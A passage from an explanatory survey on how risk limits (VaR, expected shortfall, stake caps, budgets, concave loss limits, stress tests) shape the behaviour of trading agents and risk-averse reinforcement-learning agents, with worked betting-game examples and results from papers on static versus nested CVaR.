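A fair gamble changes only the spread of the agent's final wealth, so the agent gambles as much as the cap allows when more spread benefits it and not at all when more spread harms it. When its wealth is below zero, a further loss matters little to the agent and a recovery matters a lot, so it always gambles until time runs out. When its wealth is slightly above zero, it may still gamble if enough time remains to win back a loss.

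Bets on a fair coin show the boundary falling as fewer tosses remain. Suppose the agent values positive wealth x at √x and any negative wealth at zero, and may stake at most 1 per toss. With one toss left, staking 1 gives it a value of √(x + 1) half the time and zero otherwise, which beats the √x from not betting only if x is below 1/3. With two tosses left, the agent can bet again if it loses the first, so it accepts a bet whenever its wealth is below 0.8.

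Tightening the limit lowers the boundary in the continuous model as well. A smaller R, a stricter level or a longer window reduces both the maximum position and the level of wealth at which the agent stops gambling. A shorter horizon also makes the agent stop at a lower level of wealth, but it doesn't reduce the maximum position, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that firms could judge their traders' results over shorter periods. The stock's volatility has no effect on the boundary, because a more volatile stock means a smaller maximum position and the agent's wealth moves about as much as before.

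For a stock with a positive excess return, the problem had to be solved numerically. The agent still takes the maximum position when its wealth is negative. It holds least when its wealth is slightly positive, because it then has something to lose and a loss reduces its utility most. At higher wealth, the holding grows until it reaches the cap if the utility function has the Kahneman–Tversky form, but levels off if the function is exponential.

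### How much an "effective" limit protects

The theorem's definition of "effective" is weak. It requires only that, at every time before the horizon, there is some level of wealth from which the agent can no longer get arbitrarily close to its highest possible utility. An R of 1 meets this definition, but so does an R of a million, which lets an agent with capital of 1 hold stock worth more than five million.

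Armstrong and colleagues did not require the limit to reduce utility at every level of wealth because some agents can reach their highest utility without trading. For example, if an agent's utility stops rising at a wealth of 1 and it already has 1, no limit on its trades can make it worse off. But this means the theorem establishes only that the agent loses something, not that the people who bear its losses are any safer.

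Armstrong and colleagues add a risk-averse manager who values the trader's final wealth x at −exp(−x). The trader starts with 1 and has a Kahneman–Tversky utility function with exponents of 0.5 and a loss multiplier of 2. The limit is on expected shortfall (ES) at the 1% level over 30 trading days. They calculate each person's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that person values as much as the trader's uncertain result.

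When R is close to zero, the trader can hold hardly any stock, and both certainty equivalents are about 1. As R rises, the trader's certainty equivalent keeps growing. The manager's rises slightly at first, because the stock has a good expected return and the trader can buy only a little of it. It then falls steeply, and drops below 1 once R passes about 1.3, or 130% of the starting capital. Beyond that point, the manager would be better off if the trader did nothing. With no limit, the manager's certainty equivalent would fall without bound.

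An R of 1.3 corresponds to a cap of 6.1 times the starting capital. A manager with this utility function who chose a constant holding would pick 2.4 times the starting capital, and an R of about 0.51 would stop the trader from exceeding that. The result would still differ from a constant holding, because the trader decides when to use the full cap and prefers to do so after losses. The theorem's condition does not distinguish between these values of R, but the choice of R determines whether the trading is worthwhile for the person who bears the losses.

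### A stake cap in the game of two bets

In the game, suppose the risk-neutral agent may stake at most half of its current wealth in each round. It stakes 50 in the first round and has either 150 or 50 afterwards. It then stakes half of that, and finishes with 225 after two wins, 75 after one win and one loss, or 25 after two losses. Its mean final wealth is 121, compared with 144 without a limit.

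| Limit on the risk-neutral agent | WW | WL | LW | LL | Mean | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| Stake at most half of current wealth | 225 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 121 | 35 |
| Stake at most 50 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Terminal VaR at most 25, level 20% | 250 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 126 | 15 |
| Terminal ES at most 65, level 20% | 295 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 128.6 | 35 |

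The first bet is 50 under both stake caps. After a loss, the fixed cap of 50 lets the agent stake everything it has left, while the proportional cap limits the stake to half of that. After a win, the fixed cap is stricter.

The plan under the proportional cap matches the plan under each terminal limit in the table on one measure. It has a VaR of 25 at the 20% level, like the plan under the terminal VaR limit, but it leaves 25 after LL instead of nothing. Its ES is 65, like that of the plan under the terminal ES limit, but it leaves 75 after WL or LW instead of 35. The agent accepts a lower mean in return.

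In a game this short, terminal limits can achieve everything the cap does. An agent subject to both terminal limits in the table would also choose 225/75/75/25, because it must keep 75 after WL and LW to meet the VaR limit, and then needs 25 after LL to meet the ES limit.

Applied alone, the terminal limits lead to very different bets in the second round. Under the VaR limit, the agent has 37.5 left after a first loss and stakes all of it to get back to 75. Under the ES limit, it has 35 left after a first loss and stakes nothing, but after a win it stakes 130 out of 165, a larger share than its first stake of 65 out of 100. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (Hu, Pesenti and Shi, 2026) finds the same asymmetry in continuous time, where an investor under a terminal ES limit cuts exposure after bad results but keeps it up after good ones and may even raise it near the horizon.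 A stake cap also restrains the agent after a win.

The cap becomes far more valuable in a longer game with unlimited credit. Over eight rounds, a fixed cap of 50 a round limits the agent's debt to 300, even if it loses every time. Under the proportional cap, the agent never goes into debt, because it always keeps half of what it has.

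## What limits at every step miss, and limits that count the size of a loss

A per-step limit checks one evaluation window at a time, so permitted losses can add up over many windows. It also misses the large losses that some positions carry. The remedies either keep a running total of losses or give a loss more weight than its size alone would.

### Losses that add up

Suppose an agent trades for 250 days, and each day its position has a 1% chance of losing more than the limit. It passes a VaR check at the 1% level every morning, but the chance that it exceeds the limit at least once during the year is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. This calculation treats the days as independent, which they are if the check is correct, because the 1% chance already accounts for everything known that morning, including earlier results.

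VaR also puts no limit on the size of the loss on those days. An agent could sell protection against an event with a daily probability of 0.9%. Its daily VaR at the 1% level would show a gain, yet the agent would have a 90% chance of having to pay out at least once in the year.

Smaller losses accumulate as well. With the stock from the previous section and a one-day window, a VaR limit of 1 at the 1% level caps the holding at 27.6. An agent that holds this amount all year has a one-year VaR of about 12. In the game of two bets, the risk-neutral agent under a stake cap of 50 finishes with 200/100/100/0. After two losses it has nothing left, even though it stayed within the cap in both rounds.

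A manager could respond with a stricter daily level. The chance of at least one excess is never greater than the sum of the daily levels, so a level of 0.004% keeps that chance to at most 1% over the year. This lowers the cap on the stock by 41%, from 27.6 to 16.2, and the agent's expected gain falls by the same proportion. The manager would also have to estimate a loss that occurs on one trading day in 25,000, or about once a century.

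### A trader who can use options

The theorem that per-step limits are effective applies to a trader who holds only stock and cash. Armstrong and colleagues show that a per-step ES limit fails again if the trader has limited liability and can trade any option at its Black–Scholes price.

One contract is enough to show why the cap on positions disappears. Suppose buyers pay 1 for a contract that pays 1,000 with probability 1 in 200,000. The seller's worst 1% of outcomes contains this loss, but also many gains of 1, so at the 1% level

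ES = (0.000005 × 999 − 0.009995 × 1) / 0.01 = −0.5.

Each further contract sold on the same event lowers ES by another 0.5, so someone who sells 1,000 of them has an ES of −500 but loses 999,000 if the event happens. The limit therefore doesn't cap the number of contracts sold, whereas it normally caps a stock position because each extra unit adds to the measured risk.

The general proof uses digital options that pay the trader a fixed sum if the stock finishes above some boundary and cost them a huge sum if it finishes below. The trader can find one with a negative price, a negative ES and as much expected utility as they want. Buying enough of it then covers any existing debt and meets any ES limit.

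The position becomes riskier if the stock falls towards the boundary. Armstrong and colleagues choose an option that still meets the limit until the stock has fallen by a set percentage, and is worth a great deal if the stock rises by another set percentage before then. After the rise, the trader sells the position and keeps the proceeds in cash. After the fall, the trader swaps it for a new option that meets the limit and makes up for the loss so far, as in the doubling strategy but with options instead of stakes. The chance of needing a swap is at most some π below 1, so the chance of needing n swaps is at most πⁿ.

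A trader restricted to stock can't copy the plan, because near the boundary it requires holdings far above the cap. An option combines those future trades into one contract, and the check uses only the current distribution of the contract's payoff. A fixed evaluation window doesn't prevent the strategy either, because the trader can behave in any permitted way until one window remains and then start the strategy.

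The strategy is less realistic when the window is short. As under a terminal limit, the trader can make unlimited gains only by placing the loss in states whose average price-to-probability ratio is above 1/p, which is 100 at the 1% level. If the stock has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and a year remains, these states begin about 8 standard deviations below the mean. If ten trading days remain, they begin about 38 standard deviations below it and have a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so nobody could trade a contract on them. The strategy is a more serious concern when protection against a crash costs far more than the Black–Scholes model implies, as the index options from February 2014 suggested.

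### Frozen positions and the choice of window

Projecting losses from a frozen position can overstate some losses and understate others. In the eight-round doubling plan with a first stake of 1, a manager who assumes that the stake stays at 1 throughout will overstate ordinary losses, projecting an ES at the 20% level of 2.3 when the actual figure is −0.16. The manager will also understate the largest loss, projecting 8 when the actual figure is 255. Repeating the check before every round corrects this, because each new stake has to pass.

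The correction relies on the agent placing its stakes one at a time. Suppose it can instead buy the whole doubling plan as a single contract, which pays 1 unless all eight rounds are lost, in which case it loses 255. With an eight-round window, the contract has an ES of −0.16, so the agent may hold any number of these contracts. With a one-round window, its ES is 1, because its market value drops by 1 if the first round is lost. The shorter window is safer here if the contract has a market price after one round. If nobody can value it before it matures, a one-round check may show no loss.

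A longer window is better at detecting losses that build up over several rounds. Two successive stakes of 50 can lose 100, but a one-round window never shows a loss above 50. A firm could run both checks and apply the stricter one, but it would then wrongly reject any position that either check wrongly rejects.

### Carried-over budgets

A carried-over budget addresses accumulation directly, but its effect depends on what counts against it. The table shows the risk-neutral agent's results in the game with a budget of 50.

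| Limit | WW | WL | LW | LL | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake cap of 50 in each round | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 120 |
| Budget for net losses | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 122 |
| Budget for losses, ignoring gains | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 116 |
| Budget for money staked | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 110 |

If the budget covers net losses, winnings replenish it, and the agent may stake everything it has above 50. It stakes 50 in the first round and, if it wins, 100 in the second. Both its mean and its worst result are higher than under the stake cap. If winnings don't replenish the budget, the agent can stake only 50 after a first win. If the budget covers money staked, a single stake of 50 uses it up even if the agent wins. The last row assumes the agent bets in the first round.

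Any of these budgets stops the agent from betting after one early loss. If it loses 50 in the first round, it has to skip the second, even though the second bet is just as good. The stake cap would let it stake another 50, for an expected gain of 10.

The differences between the budgets grow with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, an agent with a budget for net losses keeps staking everything above 50. It finishes with 51,250 if it wins every round, which has probability 0.6%, and with 50 otherwise. Its mean final amount is about 360, but this is the same long shot as before, except that the agent can't finish below 50. If winnings don't replenish the budget, the agent stakes 50 a round until its first loss and then stops, and its mean final amount is only about 125.

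A budget that falls only when losses occur would not stop the seller of the contract on a 1-in-200,000 event. The premiums would leave the budget intact or increase it, until a single loss exceeded it many times over. To prevent this, the manager would have to deduct the largest possible loss on each contract from the budget at the time of sale. This problem doesn't arise in the game because a bet can never lose more than its stake. A later section covers researchers' attempts to use tail budgets on language-model agents that use tools.

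### A limit on a concave utility of losses

Armstrong and Brigo propose a terminal limit that penalises larger losses more than proportionally. It ignores gains and assigns each final outcome x the value

u(x) = −(−x)^γ for x < 0, and u(x) = 0 for x ≥ 0, with γ > 1.

The agent must keep the expected value of u at or above some negative number L. If D is the agent's final debt, or zero if it has none, this means E[D^γ] ≤ |L|.

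With γ = 2, a 1% chance of owing 100 uses up 100 of this allowance, a 0.01% chance of owing 10,000 uses up 10,000, and a 0.0001% chance of owing a million uses up a million. The expected debt is 1 in all three cases, but the rarer, larger debts use up more of the allowance, so the agent can no longer keep a loss within the limit by making it larger and rarer.

The theorem concerns an agent with limited liability in a complete market. Let ξ be the price-to-probability ratio. If the agent is "difficult to satisfy", the limit reduces its best attainable utility exactly when

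E[ξ^(γ/(γ−1))] is finite.

An agent is difficult to satisfy if no finite budget for gains can bring it arbitrarily close to its highest possible utility. If a finite budget could do that, a limit on losses would make no difference. Both conditions always hold in the Black–Scholes market if the Sharpe ratio isn't zero and the agent's utility of gains is concave, unbounded above, and below some multiple of x^η for large gains x, with η below 1. Square-root utility meets these requirements, but linear utility grows too fast. For such an agent in this market, any sequence of plans that raises its expected utility without bound must also lower the expected value of u without bound.

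The proof separates the money the agent can raise by promising to pay in bad states from the gains it can buy with that money. With an interest rate of zero, the most it can raise is

|L|^(1/γ) × E[ξ^(γ/(γ−1))]^((γ−1)/γ).

If this is finite, the agent has only a finite sum to spend on gains. Under ES, the sum has no such bound. Suppose the agent owes D with probability a, in states whose average ratio is q. The buyers of this promise pay a·q·D. An ES limit mainly restricts the product a·D, so the payment grows with q as the loss becomes rarer. The concave limit restricts a·D^γ instead, so the payment can be at most

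q × a^(1−1/γ) × |L|^(1/γ).

As a shrinks, this sum falls unless q rises fast enough to compensate. In the Black–Scholes market, q grows more slowly than any power of 1/a, so the sum falls. To raise the most money, the agent has to spread its debts over many states. With γ = 2, it owes twice as much in a state where the ratio is twice as high.

In the eight-round game with unlimited credit, a limit of 75² on the agent's average squared debt means it can owe at most 2,930 after eight losses and raise at most 88 in total from all its debts. The terminal ES limit at the 20% level capped neither amount.

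Armstrong and Brigo emphasise that even a modestly concave function is enough. In the Black–Scholes market the bound is finite for every γ above 1, but it can be very large. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, a horizon of one year and L = −1, the formula gives:

| γ | Most the agent can raise |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.43 |
| 1.1 | 6.05 |
| 1.01 | about 66 million |

A limit with γ = 1.01 would therefore be effective in the theorem's sense but offer almost no protection. In markets where money in extreme states costs more, γ may need to be higher for the limit to be effective. For example, if the probability of a ratio above x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5), the expectation is finite only when γ is above 3.

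Armstrong and colleagues suggest applying the same kind of limit at every step to traders who use options. At each time t, they project the current portfolio's value to the end of the window and require its expected u to stay above the limit. They argue only briefly that this works, because the trader would need a minimum level of wealth near the horizon to comply, which guarantees a minimum expected u at the end, so the terminal theorem applies. Because this check uses the level of wealth instead of its change over the window, past losses count against the trader, as they do under a carried-over budget. A trader deep in debt may be unable to comply even by selling everything, so the firm also needs a rule for that case.

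### Risk measures that are sensitive to large losses

A concave utility function is one way to make the size of a loss count. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) describes the general property, sensitivity to large losses. A risk measure has this property if every position with some chance of a loss becomes unacceptable when the agent scales it up far enough.

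VaR and ES lack this property because doubling a position doubles its measured risk. If one unit has zero or negative measured risk, so do a million units. VaR can miss a rare loss altogether, while ES lets gains elsewhere in the tail offset it. Herdegen and colleagues object to this offsetting when the measure determines a firm's capital. The firm's creditors bear the losses from a default, but they have no direct share in the gains that made its position look safe.

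ES does better than VaR on bets with a zero or negative mean. It assigns a positive risk to every such bet except the trivial one that never gains or loses anything, whereas VaR can assign zero risk to a position that can only lose. The problem with ES therefore arises with bets that are profitable on average but carry a rare loss, which are the bets a seller of overpriced protection takes on.

Several existing measures have the property or can acquire it:

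- **Loss VaR** sets a maximum probability for every size of loss. It is sensitive to large losses if the permitted probability falls towards zero as the loss grows.
- **Adjusted ES** sets a maximum ES at every level. It has the property if the maximum is finite at every level, however small.
- **The entropic risk measure**, which underlies CARA preferences, has it too. A CARA agent with u(x) = 1 − exp(−x) accepts an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1/3, but rejects the gamble once it is about 1.83 times as large.

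For example, an adjusted ES limit might allow an ES of 10 × (1/√p − 1) at every level p. This allows 90 at the 1% level and about 4,460 at the 0.0005% level. The seller of the contract on a 1-in-200,000 event loses 999 per contract, so the second figure limits sales to four contracts. An ES limit at the 1% level alone would allow any number of contracts.

An expected-utility measure can also be insensitive to large losses. Herdegen and colleagues show that if utility is x^α for gains and −(−x)^β for losses, with both exponents between 0 and 1, the measure is sensitive to large losses only when β is greater than α. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88, so a manager who scored positions with their function would accept some gambles at any size.

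Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, connect the property to portfolio choice. They ask when a risk measure ρ prevents agents from raising mean return and lowering measured risk, both without limit, in every arbitrage-free market with one period and a finite number of assets. It does so exactly when, for every position X, ρ(tX)/t tends to the worst possible loss on X as t grows. Such a measure can permit small risks, but its treatment of very large positions approaches that of a hard floor. They also propose Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, a variant of ES that has the property and is no harder to compute.

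In a complete market, this sensitivity isn't enough. It only covers scaling up a fixed position, and the agent can instead switch to a position with a rarer loss. Suppose an adjusted ES limit allows 1/p − 1 at every level p. This is finite, so the measure is sensitive to large losses. Yet the limit lets an agent owe 1/a − 1 with probability a, however small a is, if it gains at least 1 otherwise. Buyers pay q × (1 − a) for that promise, and this price is unbounded if q is. To prevent this, the allowance must grow more slowly as p falls, as it does in the version with 1/√p. In the concave limit, γ must be large enough for the same reason.

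All these measures depend on the probabilities assigned to rare events. An event with a daily probability of 1 in 200,000 is absent from 99.5% of samples of 1,000 independent days. A manager who estimated the squared loss from such a sample would usually find none.

### Hard floors, stress scenarios and forgone gains

A hard floor requires the agent to stay above some amount in every possible outcome, so it needs no probabilities. If measured risk must double when the position doubles, and must fall by one for each unit of cash added, a hard floor is the only kind of limit that is sensitive to large losses. Herdegen and colleagues consider guaranteed solvency too expensive for financial firms, because customers would pay for it through higher fees and insurance premiums or lower interest on their savings.

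Stress tests are less demanding. The manager lists some scenarios, revalues the portfolio in each, and caps the worst loss. Armstrong and colleagues mention that stress tests may work better than VaR or ES for traders who use options, but don't analyse them. A stress test counts the full loss in each listed scenario, however improbable, but the agent can move the loss to a scenario that isn't on the list.

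Suppose the manager in the game tests only LL, where the agent must finish with at least 50. The risk-neutral agent chooses 350/0/0/50. To pass the test after losing the first round, it bets its remaining 25 on losing the second. It finishes with nothing after WL or LW, which together have a 48% probability.

The table shows how much each of these limits lowers the same agent's mean from its unrestricted value of 144. The concave limit uses γ = 2, measures losses from the starting wealth of 100, and allows an average squared loss of 1,600, the same as under the hard floor.

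| Limit | WW | WL | LW | LL | Mean | Forgone mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake cap of 50 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 24 |
| Hard floor of 50, or budget of 50 for net losses | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 122 | 22 |
| Concave limit | 248 | 67 | 67 | 18 | 124 | 20 |
| Stress test on LL | 350 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 134 | 10 |

Each unit added to the hard floor lowers the agent's mean wealth by 0.44, and a floor of 100 rules out betting. The concave limit lowers mean wealth slightly less than a floor of 50 does, and it lets the agent stake another 25 after an early loss. But it leaves the agent with only 18 after LL, because money in that outcome has a high price relative to the outcome's probability, so the agent gains by concentrating its losses there. Someone who can't survive on less than 50 would need the hard floor.

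None of the four limits constrains the logarithmic agent. It never stakes more than 24 or finishes below 64, and its average squared loss is only 215.

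## Training agents under terminal and step-by-step risk measures

The agents in the theorems know the odds and can calculate their best plan, but a reinforcement-learning agent has to find one by trial and error. Its plan is called a policy, and it gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. A trajectory is a single run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Risk-averse training either replaces that average with a risk measure or keeps the average and adds a limit on a risk measure. In both cases, the developer again has to decide whether to measure risk once or at every step.

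### Static and nested expected shortfall

A static risk measure scores the whole return once, as seen from the start, so it is the counterpart of a terminal limit. Static ES, which machine-learning researchers call static CVaR, is simply the ES of the return. A nested measure starts at the last step and works backwards. Let c(t+1) be the cost of the next step and V(t) the score of everything still to come at time t. Nested ES is then

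V(t) = ES of [c(t+1) + V(t+1)], given everything known at time t,

with V equal to zero at the end. A per-step limit looks only as far as the end of its evaluation window, whereas a nested measure looks all the way to the horizon, one step at a time.

The main attraction of nesting is time consistency, which means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) cites a proof that every time-consistent measure has this nested form if zero costs carry zero risk, higher costs never reduce risk, and a cost already known adds exactly its own amount to the risk.

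The two measures can give very different results for the same plan. At the 20% level, the eight-round doubling plan with a first stake of 1 has a static ES of −0.16 but a nested ES of 255, the largest loss possible. The agent loses each round with probability 0.4, so the worst 20% of outcomes in any round are all losses, and the recursion carries the loss of 255 back from the last round to the first. Nested ES therefore blocks the doubling plan, but it does so by treating an event with a probability of 0.07% as certain.

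### A plan that its own agent abandons

The game of two bets shows why static ES is not time consistent. Suppose the agent wants the highest possible average over the worst 70% of results. This level is far higher than any bank would use, but the inconsistency doesn't appear at low levels when there are only four possible results.

The best plan at the start is to stake 33.3 in the first round and stop after a win. After a loss, the agent stakes the remaining 66.7, which either brings it to 133.3 or leaves it with nothing.

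| Plan | WW | WL | LW | LL | Worst 70%, static | Worst 70%, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stake 33.3, then everything after a loss | 133.3 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 | 102.9 | 89.8 |
| Stake 33.3, then stop | 133.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

If the agent loses the first round and applies the same measure to the rest of the game, it abandons the plan. Staking everything now has a 40% chance of leaving it with nothing, and the worst 70% of results average 57.1, while keeping the money gives it 66.7 for certain. The loss has raised the probability of ruin from 16% to 40%, and ruin's share of the worst 70% from less than a quarter to more than half.

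An agent that stakes 33.3, then changes its mind and stops, does worse by its original standard than one that never bets. Nested ES avoids this problem because its first evaluation includes the second, and the best choice under it is not to bet at all.

In longer games, the same reversal happens at lower levels. With eight rounds and a level of 20%, the best static plan is a doubling plan that starts with a stake of 0.39 and risks the whole 100, but after a single loss the agent would rather stop.

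### Adding the running total to the state

The usual cure is to give the agent a fixed target. The average of the worst share α of results W equals

the maximum over b of { b − (1/α) × E[(b − W)⁺] },

where (b − W)⁺ is the shortfall below b. Once b is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, and ordinary training methods can handle averages. In the example, the best b is 133.3. After a first loss, the average shortfall is 53.3 if the agent stakes everything and 66.7 if it keeps its money, so it now sticks to the plan.

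An agent pursuing a target needs a measure of how far away the target is. In the game, the agent's wealth provides this. In most learning tasks, the agent's description of its situation, called the state, leaves out the rewards collected so far, so the developer has to add the running total. If later rewards count for less, the developer also has to add the current discount. Adding the total makes learning harder because it can take any value over a wide range.

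The fix makes the agent carry out its original plan, but it doesn't make that plan attractive to someone who takes over halfway. That person would see an agent risking everything to get back to 133.3, much as Basak and Shapiro's investor gambles to get back to its floor.

*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends the method to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of ES at several levels. A developer could, for example, give half the weight to the worst 20% of returns and half to the overall average. A curve replaces the single target b, and training alternates between improving the policy and updating the curve. The score never falls from one round of updates to the next, but the method doesn't guarantee the best possible policy.

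Moghimi and Ku also show how an agent's effective risk level changes during a trajectory. In their example, 60% of trajectories enter a first branch, where the return is 5, 8 or 9 with overall probabilities of 30%, 18% and 12%. The rest enter a second branch, where the return is 6, 7 or 10 with overall probabilities of 16%, 12% and 12%. The worst 40% of trajectories consists of all those that return 5 and ten percentage points of those that return 6. This tail includes half the trajectories in the first branch and a quarter of those in the second, so a policy that is optimal for static ES at 40% behaves as if its level were 50% in the first branch and 25% in the second.

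### Why tracking the level instead can fail

As a shortcut, the agent could track this moving level, which always lies between 0 and 1, instead of a running total, which has no natural bounds. Chow and colleagues proposed a training method on this basis in 2015, and many others built on it. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found problems for which the method returns the wrong policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why.

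The method works like a game against an opponent who decides which trajectories count as the tail. At each step, the opponent assigns a level to every possible next state to minimise the agent's score, but the levels must average to the current level. The agent then chooses the best action for the level it receives.

A variant of the game of two bets shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the first stake is fixed at 20, and in the second round the agent must stake everything or nothing. After a loss it has 80. It prefers to keep the 80 at levels below 80% and to stake it at levels above 80%. From a starting level of 70%, the opponent does best by assigning 80% after a loss and 63.3% after a win, when the agent keeps its 120. The method then calculates a score of

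(0.4 × 0.8 × 80 + 0.6 × 0.633 × 120) / 0.7 = 101.7.

No plan the agent can follow averages more than 97.1 over the worst 70% of results. If the agent always keeps the 80, that tail includes every trajectory with a first loss, which corresponds to a level of 100% after a loss, and the average is 97.1. If it always stakes the 80, the tail includes only the second losses, which corresponds to a level of 40%, and the average is 92.6. In the method's calculation, the agent can switch between the two actions whenever the opponent changes the level, but a real agent can take only one of them after a given loss.

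Godbout and Durand prove that the method never scores a policy below its true static score, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also construct a problem in which no single policy that tracks its level is best for every starting level, so no algorithm can find one. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. The formula for splitting the tail is still correct for a fixed policy, and Moghimi and Ku use it only to explain what a trained agent is doing.

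### How caution compounds

Nested ES has no such flaw, but it becomes more pessimistic with every step. Suppose the agent stakes 1 in each of ten rounds, regardless of earlier results. At the 20% level, static ES is 2.35. Nested ES is 10, which is the loss if the agent loses every round, an outcome with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The gap also appears with less extreme gambles. If each step adds an independent, normally distributed gain with a mean of zero, static ES grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while nested ES grows in proportion to the number of steps. With one step per day over a trading year of 252 days, nested ES is about 16 times as large as static ES.

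A developer can't remove the gap by choosing a cleverer measure for each step. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and meet the standard conditions that ES meets, only the average and the worst possible loss can be built up exactly from one-step versions. The paper also shows that time consistency is partly a matter of definition. Given a policy that no other policy beats in every case, it constructs risk measures for the later steps under which that policy remains the best choice. But someone who wants to keep using ES at a fixed level has no reason to accept those measures.

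Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, describe static risk measures as appealing because they are easy to interpret, and nested ones as typically hard to interpret. They argue that neither suits an agent that goes on learning forever. A static measure with a fixed end date leaves out everything after that date, and one without an end date would need unlimited memory. They object that the time consistency of nested measures stops new observations from changing how the agent ranks its options. This objection is less convincing, because time consistency only rules out a reversal when one option looks better in every possible next state, so news that favours one option can still change the ranking.

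Learning a nested measure is also demanding because the agent has to estimate a tail at every step. Ruszczyński and Zhang replace ES with a measure that is easier to estimate: the average, over many draws, of the worst of N possible next states. This is the reverse of training for the best of k attempts. They prove an upper bound on how much the agent loses while learning, but the bound contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps. Even with N = 2, this factor is 512 for ten steps and more than 10⁷⁵ for a year of trading days. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the bound is too large to be useful for long tasks.

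### Hedging a basket option

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compare the two approaches on a task of realistic length. Each agent sells a one-year call option on a basket of four US bank shares for a premium of about 12. At the end of the year, the buyer collects any amount by which the basket's price exceeds 100, which is roughly its starting price. The agent can trade the four shares on each of 252 days to offset its risk, and pays 0.1% of the value of every trade. A simulator fitted to market data from December 2015 to December 2025 generates the prices, with volatilities and correlations that change daily.

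Zhang and Godin trained one agent on static ES and six on nested ES at each of four ES levels. The six differ in the scoring function, a formula that lets a neural network learn VaR and ES without simulating many continuations from every state. The table shows each agent's average loss in the worst share of 10,000 test runs, where the share is set by the level used in its training.

| Level | Static agent | Six nested agents |
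|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 3.76 | 4.31 to 4.58 |
| 5% | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 2.5% | 4.81 | 6.30 to 6.90 |
| 1% | 9.42 | 8.77 to 11.05 |

At the first three levels, the static agent has the smallest tail loss, as expected, since the test uses the measure it trained on. At 1%, however, four of the six nested agents have smaller tail losses. The static agents earn more on average. At the 5% level, the static agent makes an average profit of 0.22, while the nested agents lose between 1.09 and 1.13. But the static agent's results vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.64, compared with 1.71 to 1.94 for the nested agents.

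Zhang and Godin attribute the difference to the static agent's tendency to hold more shares than the nested agents. Share prices rise on average, so the extra shares build up gains that protect against a shortfall at the end, but they also cause larger swings along the way. The nested agents give up these gains because they account for the risk of every swing.

The order changes when the option has less time to run. Zhang and Godin tested the same agents, trained on a full year, on shorter options. These are the results for the agents trained at the 5% level, again as average losses in the worst 5% of runs:

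| Months to expiry | Static agent | Six nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| 8 | 4.22 | 3.93 to 4.37 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.58 to 3.81 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

When four months or less remain, the nested agent has a smaller tail loss than the static agent at each of the four training levels. A bank that might reassess or close the position partway through the year could therefore prefer a nested agent, even though the static one is better over the full year.

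The comparison may be somewhat unfair to static ES. The state that Zhang and Godin describe includes prices, volatilities, correlations and current holdings, but not the cash account. They leave it out because adding a fixed sum to every outcome doesn't change which policy has the lowest ES. But a static agent's best action can depend on its gains and losses so far, as it did in the game of two bets. Without the cash account, the agent has to infer those gains and losses from the rest of the state, so it may not have found its best policy.

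The nested scores are hard to use as a guide to possible losses. Leaving out the premium, the static agent at the 5% level has an ES of about 16, while the networks estimate the other agents' nested ES at between 108 and 138. Across all levels, the nested figure is between 4.8 and 18.6 times the static one. The networks also underestimate nested ES. For two of the agents, Zhang and Godin recalculated it with a slower method based on repeated simulation and got about 150 and 154, where the networks had estimated 137 and 108. A manager would have trouble choosing a limit in these units, and an agent could appear to comply because its own estimate was wrong.

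### Limits on single steps

A third approach is to limit the risk of individual steps without nesting. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, pool the steps of all trajectories, give later steps less weight, and limit the ES of the cost of a single step. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes ES. For costs, each has the form

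the minimum over b of { b + E[g(cost − b)] },

and choosing g(x) = max(x, 0)/α gives ES. As with static ES, fixing b turns the problem into one about averages. A standard training algorithm can then improve the policy while an outer loop adjusts b and the penalty for exceeding the limit.

This limit only has to hold across the pooled steps, whereas the per-step limits on traders must hold in every situation. It also doesn't account for how costs accumulate within a trajectory, so apart from the weighting, a trajectory with a hundred costly steps counts the same as a hundred trajectories with one costly step each.

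Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated robot that has to navigate without breaking safety rules. Across four tasks, an agent trained with no limit broke a rule on an average of between 38 and 207 steps per episode. With the limit, the average was zero in all four. The effect on reward varied widely. In the Button task, reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6, while in the Push task it rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

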